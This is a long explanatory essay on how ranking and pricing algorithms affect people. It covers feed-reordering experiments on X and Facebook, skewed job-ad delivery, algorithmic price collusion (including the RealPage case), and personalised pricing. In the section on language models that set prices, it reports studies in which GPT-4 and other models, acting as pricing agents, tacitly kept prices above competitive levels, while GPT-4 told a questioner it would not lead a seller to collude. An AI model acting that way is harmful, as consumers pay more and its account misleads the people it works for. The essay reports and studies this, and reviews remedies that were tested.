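In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered people's X feeds without the platform's help. They recruited 1,256 American X users during the 2024 presidential campaign, who installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a server each time they opened X. A language model on the server identified political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democracy, and the server sent the feed back in a new order.

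The details are in a preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). The model checked each political post for eight warning signs, such as support for political violence or opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged posts with at least four. These made up about a tenth of what people normally saw. After three days without changes, the experiment altered the feeds for a week:

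| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including a control group | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure compared with the control group | 91% lower | 23% higher |
| Warmth towards the other party, afterwards | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Anger while scrolling (0–100 scale) | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |

Only the first group had the posts already in their feeds rearranged. The researchers couldn't access all of X's posts, so they showed the second group hostile posts from other participants' feeds. People in the first group could still find every post by scrolling far enough, but few did, so moving a post far down was almost the same as removing it.

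Piccardi and colleagues compare the week's effect, two degrees of warmth, to about three years of change in American affective polarisation. But the estimates are imprecise: the 95% confidence interval for the first group runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to nothing. The effects on anger and sadness no longer showed up in the final survey, taken the day after the experiment ended, and it is unknown whether the warmth lasted any longer.

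About three-quarters of participants said the extension hadn't affected their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. So people's feelings about their opponents could shift slightly without their knowing that anyone had reordered the feed. The new order didn't significantly change how often they liked or reposted, which suggests a platform could rank hostile posts lower without losing much engagement.

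### Switching X's algorithm on

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the algorithm X itself used. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 active American users to keep to a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

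Switching the algorithmic feed on changed people's political attitudes, but switching it off had no significant effect, much as on Facebook. Among the roughly 1,200 people who had started with the chronological feed, those who moved to the algorithmic one gave more priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime (by 4.7 percentage points). About 25% of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. They were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Across all the questions on policy and current events, their views became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Affective polarisation and party loyalty did not change measurably, whichever way people switched.

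Gauthier and colleagues think that the accounts people follow explain much of the asymmetry. X's algorithm showed users 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations than the chronological feed did. Some people who saw conservative activists in the algorithmic feed began to follow them, so they would still see those activists' posts if they went back to the chronological feed. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts.

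If this is right, an experiment that switches an algorithm off can miss most of what the algorithm has already done. The explanation also fits an experiment in which people deactivated their Facebook accounts before the 2020 election. Deactivation reduced reported support for Trump, although the effect fell short of the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

Another possible explanation is that people who had picked the chronological feed, and so opted out of the default, may react differently to new content. The result held when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they can't adjust for personality. Their results also come mainly from Republicans and independents, as Democrats' views barely changed.

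The findings do not show that anyone at X designed the feed to favour conservatives. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm, introduced in 2016, prioritised right-wing content long before Elon Musk bought the company.

### Why the results differ

The three experiments changed different things and asked people different questions.

| | Guess and colleagues | Piccardi and colleagues | Gauthier and colleagues |
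|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Algorithm off | Hostile posts moved or added | Algorithm on or off |
| Duration | 3 months | 1 week | 7 weeks |
| Political share of the feed | About 14% (Facebook) | 32% | 47–50% |
| Feelings about the other party | No measurable effect | About 2 degrees | No measurable effect |
| Views on issues and events | No measurable effect | Not a main outcome | 0.12 SD if switched on |

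The platform probably matters a good deal. The studies define political content somewhat differently, but participants clearly saw far more of it on X than on Facebook, so a change in ranking could affect more political posts. Piccardi and colleagues also picked out the posts most likely to provoke hostility. A chronological feed changes the whole feed at once, and some of the changes may offset each other. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil content but increased untrustworthy content.

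The experiments also measured different outcomes. Most people have known for years how they feel about the other party, while their opinion of a new criminal investigation is easier to change. This could explain why Gauthier and colleagues found that opinions on current events shifted but partisanship didn't. The length of the experiments seems to explain less, since the shortest was the one that changed people's feelings about the other party.

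All three also share a limitation, which is that they changed the feeds of a few thousand people in a country where everyone else's feed stayed the same. Suppose a person's attitude Y depends on their own feed and on everybody's:

Y = a × (own feed) + b × (average feed) + everything else

A small experiment that changes the ranking for some users measures only the effect of a user's own feed, because the average feed across the platform is practically the same for both groups. If a platform changed the ranking for everyone, attitudes would move by that effect plus the effect of other people's feeds changing. The second effect includes arguments with friends whose feeds have also changed, and posts that politicians write to suit the new ranking. It could be larger than the first effect or have the opposite sign, and an experiment on individual users can't measure it.

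### What engagement ranking rewards

Knowing which posts a ranking favours helps us guess at b. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited Twitter in February 2023, when its algorithm ranked tweets by how likely a user was to reply, repost, linger and so on. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets from the algorithmic feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated the tweets in random order.

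The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers felt worse about those opponents after reading the algorithm's tweets, though this measures a reaction to one tweet and may not last. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) also found that the algorithm amplified emotional and toxic tweets.

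Milli and colleagues tested whether people want angry tweets by asking participants if they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Overall, participants liked the algorithm's selection slightly better than the newest tweets (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political tweets less (by 0.18). Twitter's own tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. So, at least in politics, a system that optimises engagement gives people what they engage with, which differs from what they say they want.

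Milli and colleagues then re-sorted the same tweets, about twenty per person, by what each participant said they wanted. The new order contained less anger and less partisan content, but almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. The European Commission wants TikTok to rely more on stated preferences, but people may ask for a calmer feed that is also more one-sided. However, with only about twenty tweets per person, there were few polite tweets from the other side to include.

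### How publishers and parties adapted in 2018

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would rank posts by "meaningful social interactions", which gave more weight to posts that friends discussed. Because the change affected everyone, it offers some evidence about the effect of ranking across a whole platform, but it left no control group.

Suppose a ranking system that used to count only likes starts counting each comment as ten likes. A local paper's report on a new library gets 100 likes and 2 comments, for a score of 120. Its report on a dispute over the library's books gets 40 likes and 20 comments, for a score of 240. The first story would have ranked higher under the old system, but the second now has twice its score. An editor who sees these numbers every week will probably publish more stories about disputes.

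Facebook told publishers that pages whose posts people rarely react to or comment on could lose the most reach, according to *Facebook Friends?*, a study of nonprofit publishers. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the change was meant to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being. A press report in the records of the U.S. Congress (2021) describes internal documents in which staff warned of the opposite effect. Company researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism.

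Outside data suggest the same thing but are less conclusive. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change* (2019) reports an analysis by the tracking company NewsWhip that found articles on divisive topics had risen. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study in which Republican groups gained an advantage around the end of 2018, although Democratic groups posted more often. The researchers said they couldn't establish the cause without seeing the algorithm.

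The internal findings are the best evidence here, because Facebook's researchers had data that outsiders lacked and little reason to make the company look bad. The findings suggest that ranking can lead people to write angrier posts, which then appear in chronological feeds too. In an experiment like the one in 2020, both groups would see those posts, so the experiment would find no difference between them.

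Publishers who adapted may not have benefited for long. Facebook later cut back civic content, and *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that news became less visible on the platform.

### Job adverts that reached different people

Ranking can also affect people's opportunities without changing anybody's mind. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues provide the best-known evidence in *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019). They bought Facebook adverts for several kinds of job, with the same budget and targeting, so that each advert could have reached the same people. Facebook's software chose which of those people saw which advert.

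The advertiser had not asked for an audience of any particular gender or race. In the most extreme cases, though, job adverts for the lumber industry reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. Those for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and those for taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black.

Facebook sells each advertising slot through an automated auction. An advert's score depends on the advertiser's bid, an estimate of how likely the user is to respond, and a measure of quality. Leaving quality aside, suppose a lumber company bids €1 for a click, and the software predicts that 2% of men and 1.6% of women will click. The advert is worth 2 cents per man and 1.6 cents per woman. If the best rival advert is worth 1.8 cents for everybody, the lumber advert wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman. A modest difference in predicted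 interest leaves women with no chance of seeing the job. (Rival bids vary in practice, so the real skew is less complete.)

To test whether software was reacting to the images, the researchers made some of them almost transparent, so that they looked blank to people but a computer could still read them. Facebook still showed the stereotypically male images to more men, which suggests that automated image analysis affected delivery before users could respond to the pictures. Adverts with smaller budgets also reached a higher share of men, apparently because competition from other advertisers makes women's attention more expensive.

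Very little of this was visible from outside. A woman who didn't see the lumber advert couldn't know it existed. An advertiser could look up the audience's sex and age in Facebook's reports, but not its race. To work that out, Ali and colleagues used North Carolina voter records to target white voters in some regions and Black voters in others, then checked where Facebook had shown the adverts. Meta later agreed to reduce such differences for housing adverts.

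The study measured who saw a job advert, but not who applied or was hired, and someone who misses one vacancy may find another. Even so, the skews in who saw the adverts are far larger than any effect on political attitudes found in the feed experiments.

### What a small average means

Effects of 0.12 and 0.03 standard deviations are small for one person, but their importance depends on how many people a platform reaches. If opinion on a question follows a bell curve, the public is evenly divided, and a ranking moves everyone by d standard deviations in the same direction, the share of people who cross the midpoint is about 0.4 × d. The table applies this formula to a platform with 200 million users. The last column gives the number of people an experiment would need in each group for the effect to be twice its standard error, the same standard as for the couriers.

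| Shift (d) | Users who cross the midpoint | As a share | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 9.6 million | 4.8% | About 560 |
| 0.03 | 2.4 million | 1.2% | About 8,900 |
| 0.01 | 800,000 | 0.4% | 80,000 |

The top row matches the size of the effect that Gauthier and colleagues found, but their figure shouldn't be applied to all of X because it comes from the minority of users who had avoided the algorithm. Most of them gave the same answers as the people who stayed on the chronological feed. A ranking can also push some users left and others right, leaving the totals almost unchanged. A change in survey answers also doesn't necessarily change votes, and Kalla and Broockman's best estimate for the average effect of campaign contact on votes in general elections was zero.

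The bottom row matters more for oversight because none of the experiments described here could detect a shift of 0.01 standard deviations, yet a shift that small could decide a close referendum. Researchers who know people's earlier views could use smaller groups, but would probably still need tens of thousands of volunteers. A large platform can run a test of that size on its own users in an afternoon, although it would also have to survey them about their views.

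## Do pricing algorithms raise prices without an agreement between people?

It is hard to know what a price would have been without pricing software. Economists usually compare the actual price with the competitive price, which rivals would settle on if each maximized its own profit in the current period. Algorithmic collusion keeps prices above this level.

### Why a firm may choose not to undercut

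In an invented example, two firms sell similar products, and each earns 50 a period when both charge a high price. If one firm undercuts the other, customers switch to it and it earns 90 for one period. The rival then retaliates with low prices, and the firm that undercut earns 20 in every later period. Both firms have a discount factor of 0.95, meaning they value 1 earned next period as much as 0.95 earned today.

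Holding the price: 50 / (1 − 0.95) = 1,000

Undercutting: 90 + 0.95 × 20 / (1 − 0.95) = 90 + 380 = 470

Two firms can hold the price without communicating if each expects the other to retaliate against a cut. Holding the price is then more profitable for each firm than cutting it at any discount factor above about 0.57.

The retaliation doesn't have to last for ever either. Undercutting earns an extra 40 at first, then costs 30 in each period of low prices. One period of retaliation is too short to deter it, since losing 30 next period is equivalent to losing only 28.5 today. Two periods are enough, since they cost about 56 in today's terms.

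The rival's reaction speed also matters. If the rival took 11 periods to notice the price cut, the undercutter would earn 90 in each of them, and undercutting would be worth slightly more than 1,000. Software that checks competitors' prices every few minutes can therefore help keep prices high just by reacting sooner than a person would.

### How software can find this out

Many of the studies use Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table that estimates the long-run value of each price in each situation. After every period, it updates the estimate for the price it has just tried. With a learning rate of 0.1, the rule is

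New estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × (profit now + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

Suppose a program starts with incorrect estimates of 700 for the value of undercutting and 600 for the value of holding the price. Its estimate for a price war is already correct at 400, the value of earning 20 a period forever. In each round it undercuts once and, after the high price has returned, holds once.

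| Round | Estimate for holding | Estimate for undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 600 | 700 |
| 1 | 609 | 677 |
| 2 | 616 | 656 |
| 3 | 620 | 638 |
| 4 | 622 | 621 |

After four rounds, the program's estimate is highest for holding the price. If the rival keeps cooperating, that estimate climbs towards 1,000. The programmer supplied only the objective, long-run profit, and never mentioned retaliation or cooperation.

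This example assumes the rival will retaliate, but in practice both programs start out untrained. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that a program can't learn to collude while its rival is experimenting with random prices, because a rival that prices at random isn't retaliating. Collusion can develop only once the programs experiment less.

### Simulated markets

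In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let Q-learning programs compete in a simulated market. In the main version, two firms chose among 15 prices, and each program remembered only the previous period's prices. Although the programs could not communicate, they learned to charge more than the competitive price, and typically gained 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a single owner of both firms could have made.

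To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other responded with low prices for a few periods, and then both gradually raised their prices again. The result held when firms had different costs or demand was uncertain. It weakened with more competitors, with programs earning 64% of the possible extra profit when there were three firms and 56% when there were four.

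One objection is that these programs learn far too slowly. They needed about a million periods, which would take 114 years for a shop that changed its price once an hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* partly answers this by showing that more advanced algorithms learned to collude much faster in the same simulated market, though only in some runs.

A company could also train its pricing software in a simulation before using it to set prices. But *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, describes a study in which collusion broke down when programs moved from their training environment to the market. The review finds little evidence that companies commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

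Competing firms may not have equally good software. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review, describes an experiment that paired a Q-learning program with a faster learner. The faster program exploited the slower one instead of colluding with it.

The results also depend on how the program updates its estimates. A basic Q-learning program updates its estimate only for the price it actually charged. If it happens to try a low price during a price war, it may record that price as bad and hardly ever try it again. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites simulations in which such programs kept prices close to the monopoly level, while programs that also estimated what other prices would have earned priced competitively. High prices that result from this mistake involve no threat of retaliation, so a test for retaliation can miss them.

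These simulations show that collusion without instructions is possible. They say little about how common it is.

### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations must report every price change to the authorities, so the researchers had detailed price data, but they had no list of the stations that used the software.

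The researchers therefore looked for stations whose pricing suddenly shifted in ways typical of software, such as more frequent changes and quicker reactions to rivals. Stations with rising margins might be more likely to buy software, which would make its effect on margins look larger than it was. To account for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand was adopting the software.

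Margins did not rise at stations without a nearby competitor. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. In the 2020 version of the study, margins rose by about 9% on average, and by about 28% where both stations in a pair had adopted it. The increase began roughly a year after adoption, which would fit with the software needing time to learn. A station's margin is a small part of the pump price. If the margin were 8 cents a litre, drivers would pay just over 2 cents more per litre after a 28% rise.

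The comparison with isolated stations is the most persuasive part of the evidence. If the software had only helped stations judge demand, it should have raised margins at isolated stations too. But the researchers had to infer which stations had adopted the software, and a brand that buys it may change other things at the same time.

The price data also can't show whether the software learned to retaliate or somebody programmed it to match a rival's price. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2021) shows that even simple rules can raise prices when one firm can change its price faster than another. The slower firm has less to gain from cutting its price because the faster one will respond almost at once. In either case, drivers pay more without station managers having to agree on anything.

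### Language models that set prices

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, avoid the problem of slow learning because their developers have already trained them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market much like the one Calvano and colleagues used. In each of a run's 300 periods, each copy received the prices from the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits from those periods, and notes it had written for itself. The copies couldn't send each other messages, and neither had information that its competitor was a computer.

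The researchers tested two sets of instructions, with 21 runs each. In both, they asked for the highest long-run profit. In the first, they also warned against actions that "undermine profitability", while in the second they mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended above the competitive level under both sets, but they were considerably higher under the first, where total profits were close to what a monopolist would earn.

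In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using the first set of instructions. The average price was 1.79, about 22% above the competitive price of 1.47 but below the monopoly price of 1.92.

The models' notes help explain the high prices. Of the 239 sentences in them that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set prices again. Its prices rose slightly, by 0.039 on average.

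The evidence that the models punish each other is weaker. Under the first set of instructions, a model followed a rival's price cut of 10 cents with a cut of about 1 cent in the next period. Even if the rival's cut were permanent, the same estimates imply that the model would eventually cut its own price by only about 2 cents. Retaliation that small would hardly deter a rival, although a larger or more sudden cut might provoke a stronger reaction. Perhaps the models mostly avoid price wars because their training data included warnings that price wars are bad for business.

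Another result gives some reason to doubt that the high prices would last. When Fish and colleagues gave the two firms different instructions, the firm whose instructions mentioned undercutting earned more. A company that tried both versions would have a reason to switch to that one, and if its rival did the same, prices would fall. They would still stay above the competitive level, because even when both GPT-4 agents had the undercutting instructions, they charged an average of 1.69.

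*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The difference between the two sets of instructions appeared again, but prices were lower. The share of runs that ended above the competitive price was 76% under the first set and 29% under the second, where the average price was below the competitive level. The tendency to collude therefore seems to vary a lot between models.

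Garra also tested three remedies. A warning in the software's instructions lowered prices but did not eliminate overcharging. Deducting the damages a firm could expect to pay for overcharging brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding a third seller with random prices lowered them the most. These results suggest that changing what firms earn or whom they compete with works better than putting a warning in the instructions. They are preliminary, because the experiment cost about $100 and used only one model.

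Companies have started to use such tools. Fish and colleagues mention Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. They also cite a study in which companies that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than others, though companies with growing markups may be more likely to invest in AI. A well-meaning shop owner might not notice collusion. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered no.

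### RealPage and American rents

The most important legal case concerns software that many competitors shared. RealPage is the largest provider of commercial software for setting rents for American apartments. The US Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six property managers to the case in January 2025.

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that landlords who used two of RealPage's products supplied private data, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. RealPage allegedly trained its models on the pooled data and used them to recommend rents to landlords competing for the same tenants. The statement also alleges that RealPage and landlords knew this would align rents, that they used a phrase about a rising tide lifting all ships, and that landlords discussed pricing at meetings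 for users of the software.

Private data matter because advertised rents can hide discounts. A landlord can advertise a flat at $2,000 and quietly offer a month free, and competitors may take months to find out. In the example of the two firms, undercutting was profitable only if the rival was slow to notice. Pooled data on signed leases could remove that delay. The Justice Department argues that firms should not base their prices on competitors' confidential data at all, so its case does not depend on retaliation.

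The software also contained "guardrails", rules that could override the model's normal recommendation. The Justice Department alleges that they tended to push rents above the competitive level. One limited how far the recommended rent could move in a day. If such a rule allowed rises of 3% but falls of only 1% (both figures are invented), a rent of $2,000 could rise to $2,060 overnight and then take three days to come back down. Another guardrail raised the recommended rent once a type of flat had reached its target occupancy.

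Landlords using RealPage's software could also switch on automatic acceptance, which applied recommended rents that fell within certain limits. With this feature on, the software was a clear case of back-end optimisation. A manager who did review the recommendations could not tell from a single reasonable-looking rent that competitors were getting similar advice.

There are two main estimates of the effect on rents. Calder-Wang and Kim (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, estimated that coordination through pricing software added about $25 a month to the rent of each of some 4.2 million flats. In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers put the figure at $70 a month, or $3.8 billion for 2023.

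Both figures depend on a model of what rents would have been without coordination, which probably explains much of the gap between them. Calder-Wang and Kim also found that landlords using the software raised rents more in good times and lowered them more in bad times than other landlords. So some of the increases came from software following the market more closely, which isn't collusion.

### The settlements

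RealPage and the Justice Department agreed to settle in November 2025. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing and did not have to pay a fine. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) contains these main terms:

- When the software recommends a rent, it may not use private data from competing landlords, apart from a few narrow exceptions.
- RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from a current lease.
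- Models trained on the data may not distinguish between areas smaller than a state, and for future models the limit is the whole country.
- Each landlord must set its own limits for automatic acceptance.
- Limits on daily changes must be the same for rises and falls.
- RealPage may not discourage landlords from overriding a recommendation, or reward them for accepting one.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months.

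RealPage has to follow these terms while the court considers them. The Justice Department was still defending the settlement in May against a group that wants stricter enforcement (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*).

Several landlords have settled separately. The largest is Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 homes, according to Courthouse News. The US District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina's *Final Judgment* (2026) bars Greystar from using software trained on other owners' private data. However, it exempts any product that complies with RealPage's settlement, which allows training on year-old data.

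Renters had brought their own lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large owners and operators. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The settlements cover people who rented from October 2018 to November 2025 in buildings licensed to use RealPage's software. The settling companies deny wrongdoing, according to Angeion Group's official claims website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

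At an estimated $25 a month on 4.2 million flats, renters would have overpaid by about $9 billion over those seven years. The settlements would return around 4% of that before legal fees. This comparison is rough because the estimate and the settlements don't cover exactly the same flats.

The states are still pursuing the case. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that its federal settlement leaves their claims without a purpose. Nine states settled with the landlord LivCor for $7 million in June 2026, but the Colorado Attorney General's *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal With Prejudice* (2026) leaves them free to seek damages for their residents. A judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date in the District of Columbia's separate lawsuit against RealPage and several landlords,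 according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

### Why an agreement matters

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Firms that watch each other and independently keep their prices high do not break it, so the two firms in the example would be acting lawfully, as would two petrol stations whose separate programs had learned to do the same.

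So far, the American cases about pricing software have involved something that prosecutors or claimants could call an agreement. *Learning to Charge More* cites Topkins, in which poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to set them. In the RealPage case, the Justice Department argues that landlords entered an agreement by licensing the software and sharing their data, because they understood that this would probably align their pricing.

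A case about Las Vegas hotels shows how much the shared data matter. Several hotels on the Strip had licensed pricing software from Cendyn, and guests sued. In August 2025 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled against the guests. By then they had dropped their claim that the hotels had conspired, and argued that the licences themselves reduced competition. The court held that competitors don't restrain trade merely by independently buying the same software. The guests had not alleged that the software passed one hotel's confidential information to another.

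EU law goes a little further, because Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty also bans "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing, even without a full agreement. In the Eturas case of 2016, the administrator of a Lithuanian booking system told travel agencies in an internal message that it was capping online discounts at 3%. The Court of Justice held that a court could presume that agencies which knew of the message and did not object had taken part in a concerted practice. But firms are still allowed to adapt to what they see competitors doing, and if two programs learn to keep prices high by tracking each other's prices, there is no message for a firm to object to.

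### New laws on shared pricing software

California and New York have both changed their competition laws. Since January 2026, California has banned the use of a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement that restrains trade. The term covers software that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. California also bans coercing someone into adopting the price that such software recommends. Cases are now easier to bring because claimants no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

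New York's law covers only rents but is stricter. Albertson, Ensign and colleagues, in *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement*, explain that the law broadly prohibits rent-setting software that draws on data from several unrelated landlords, even if the data are public. RealPage's federal settlement, by contrast, allows the software to use competitors' advertised rents.

| | US federal law | EU law | California | New York (rents only) |
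|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors' separate programs learn to keep prices high | Lawful | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| Competitors independently buy the same software, which pools no private data | Lawful under the Cendyn ruling | Probably lawful | Lawful without an agreement or coercion | Banned if it draws on several landlords' data |
| The shared software pools competitors' private data | Unlawful, according to the Justice Department | Probably unlawful | Unlawful with an agreement or coercion | Banned |

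The German study gives some support to New York's stricter approach, because the petrol stations' prices were public. If software can raise margins using only public prices, restricting private data won't always be enough. But a landlord who can't use software to look at advertised rents may find it harder to notice that a competitor has lowered its rents.

None of these laws clearly covers separate programs that learn to collude. An old argument for leaving such behaviour alone, made by the American lawyer Donald Turner in 1962, is that a court can't sensibly order a firm to ignore its competitors' prices, because it is unclear what a station manager would then do differently. The argument is weaker for software, because a court could order a company to change the program's objective or learning method. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington,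 2018) proposes banning pricing algorithms that have certain collusive properties, even if nobody agreed to use them. Regulators would then need a reliable test for those properties, but a program that responds quickly to a competitor's price cut may be either colluding or competing.

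## Does telling the customer about a personalised price help?

Personalised pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing, uses data about a person to set the price that person pays, so two people can see different prices for the same thing at the same time. It differs from dynamic pricing, in which the price changes for everyone as supply or demand changes.

Disclosure is the most natural remedy under a rule with an exposure trigger. If people see a price without knowing how software chose it, the seller can tell them. The EU AI Act requires disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes, and New York now requires it for personalised prices.

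### How a shop fits a price to a person

The software first estimates how likely a customer is to buy at each price, using data such as location, past purchases and browsing. It then picks the price with the highest expected profit:

Expected profit = (price − cost) × chance of a sale

Suppose a lamp costs a shop €10. One customer has been comparing prices on other sites. Another has just clicked on fast shipping, which Dayen (2025) cites as one sign that someone will tolerate a higher price.

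| Price | Customer who compares | Customer in a hurry | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| €14 | 60% chance, €2.40 | 80% chance, €3.20 | €5.60 |
| €16 | 35% chance, €2.10 | 70% chance, €4.20 | €6.30 |

The software offers the lamp to the first customer for €14 and to the second for €16. Each sees one plausible price. The second customer would see the same screen in a shop that charged everybody €16.

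A shop can also set prices for groups, such as everyone in one city. Dayen describes a reporter who got a hotel quote of $829 a night in San Francisco. When the reporter used software that made the connection seem to come from Phoenix or Kansas City, the price fell by more than $500.

### What the Federal Trade Commission found

In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, ordered eight companies that help retailers set prices to hand over information. Its staff published their first findings in January 2025, drawing on documents from six of the companies, including Mastercard, Accenture and McKinsey. The six had at least 250 clients, from grocery stores to clothes shops. Retailers could tailor prices using details as small as a customer's mouse movements or the products left in an online basket.

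The study is good evidence that companies sell the tools, but weak evidence of how often shoppers pay more because of them, since confidentiality rules limited FTC staff to hypothetical examples. In a separate post, the staff called the practice "relatively nascent".

In one of the hypothetical examples, software identifies a shopper as a new parent and puts more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of results. Every thermometer could still cost the same for everyone. The parent may spend more without seeing a personalised price, so a notice about prices would not help.

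### The Instacart tests

The best data on actual prices come from tests of Instacart, an American grocery delivery company. *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests that Groundwork Collaborative, a think tank, ran in September 2025 with Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, and More Perfect Union, a nonprofit news organisation. In each test, volunteers put the same 18 to 20 items from the same shop into their online baskets at the same time and took screenshots of the prices. Most did this on a video call. Of the 437 volunteers, 193 sent in usable data.

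About three-quarters of the items had more than one price. Among those items, the highest price averaged 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. Totals for the same basket differed by about 7%. At a Safeway in Seattle, some people saw a total of $114.34 and others saw $119.85 or $123.93.

The differences are hard to notice. At that Safeway, for example, a box of crackers cost $3.99 for 8% of shoppers, $4.31 for another 8%, $4.69 for 22% and $4.89 for 62%. Two friends who compared their screens would have seen the same price about 45% of the time. About 36 people would have had to check at the same time for a 95% chance that at least one of them saw the lowest price.

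Groundwork Collaborative estimates that such differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. This is 7% of what Instacart says such a family spends on groceries, so the estimate in effect compares a family that always gets the most expensive basket with one that always gets the cheapest. It also doesn't show what people would have paid without the tests. Instacart said most customers saw the standard price. If the standard price of the crackers was $4.89, the test gave 38% of shoppers a discount and charged nobody extra. But at a Target in Minnesota, only 5% of shoppers saw the highest total, which looks more like a surcharge.

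The researchers found no meaningful link between the prices people saw and their age, race, gender, income or use of Instacart. This fits the company's statement that it assigned prices at random and used no personal data. So the best-documented case of people seeing different prices was probably not personalised pricing.

Instacart had told retailers on its website that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment". After the study came out in December 2025, the company ended all price tests on individual items (Fortune, 2025). It said two families buying the same items at the same time from the same store now "see the same prices — period", in a statement quoted in BGR's *Instacart Ends AI Price Experiment After Consumer Reports Investigation*. There was no notice beside the prices, and the change came about because a few hundred volunteers compared their screens.

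### Can personalised prices help poorer buyers?

Some economists argue that restricting personalised pricing would threaten discounts. Dayen finds it hard to believe that companies would hire the most sophisticated engineers to reduce their revenues, but a lower price for some customers can raise revenue. If the shop had to charge both customers the same price for the lamp, it would choose €16, because its expected profit would be €6.30 instead of €5.60. With personalised pricing, the customer who compares pays €14, the other customer still pays €16, and the shop's expected profit rises to €6.60.

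A small change to the example reverses this. Suppose the customer who compares had only a 10% chance of buying at €16. The best single price would then be €14, and personalised pricing would raise the price for the customer in a hurry without lowering anyone else's.

In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra used experiments at the recruitment site ZipRecruiter to compare personalised prices with the most profitable single price. More than 60% of customers would be better off with personalised prices, but customers as a whole would be worse off. The company's expected profit would rise by 19%. The customers were businesses, so the results don't show what would happen to poorer households.

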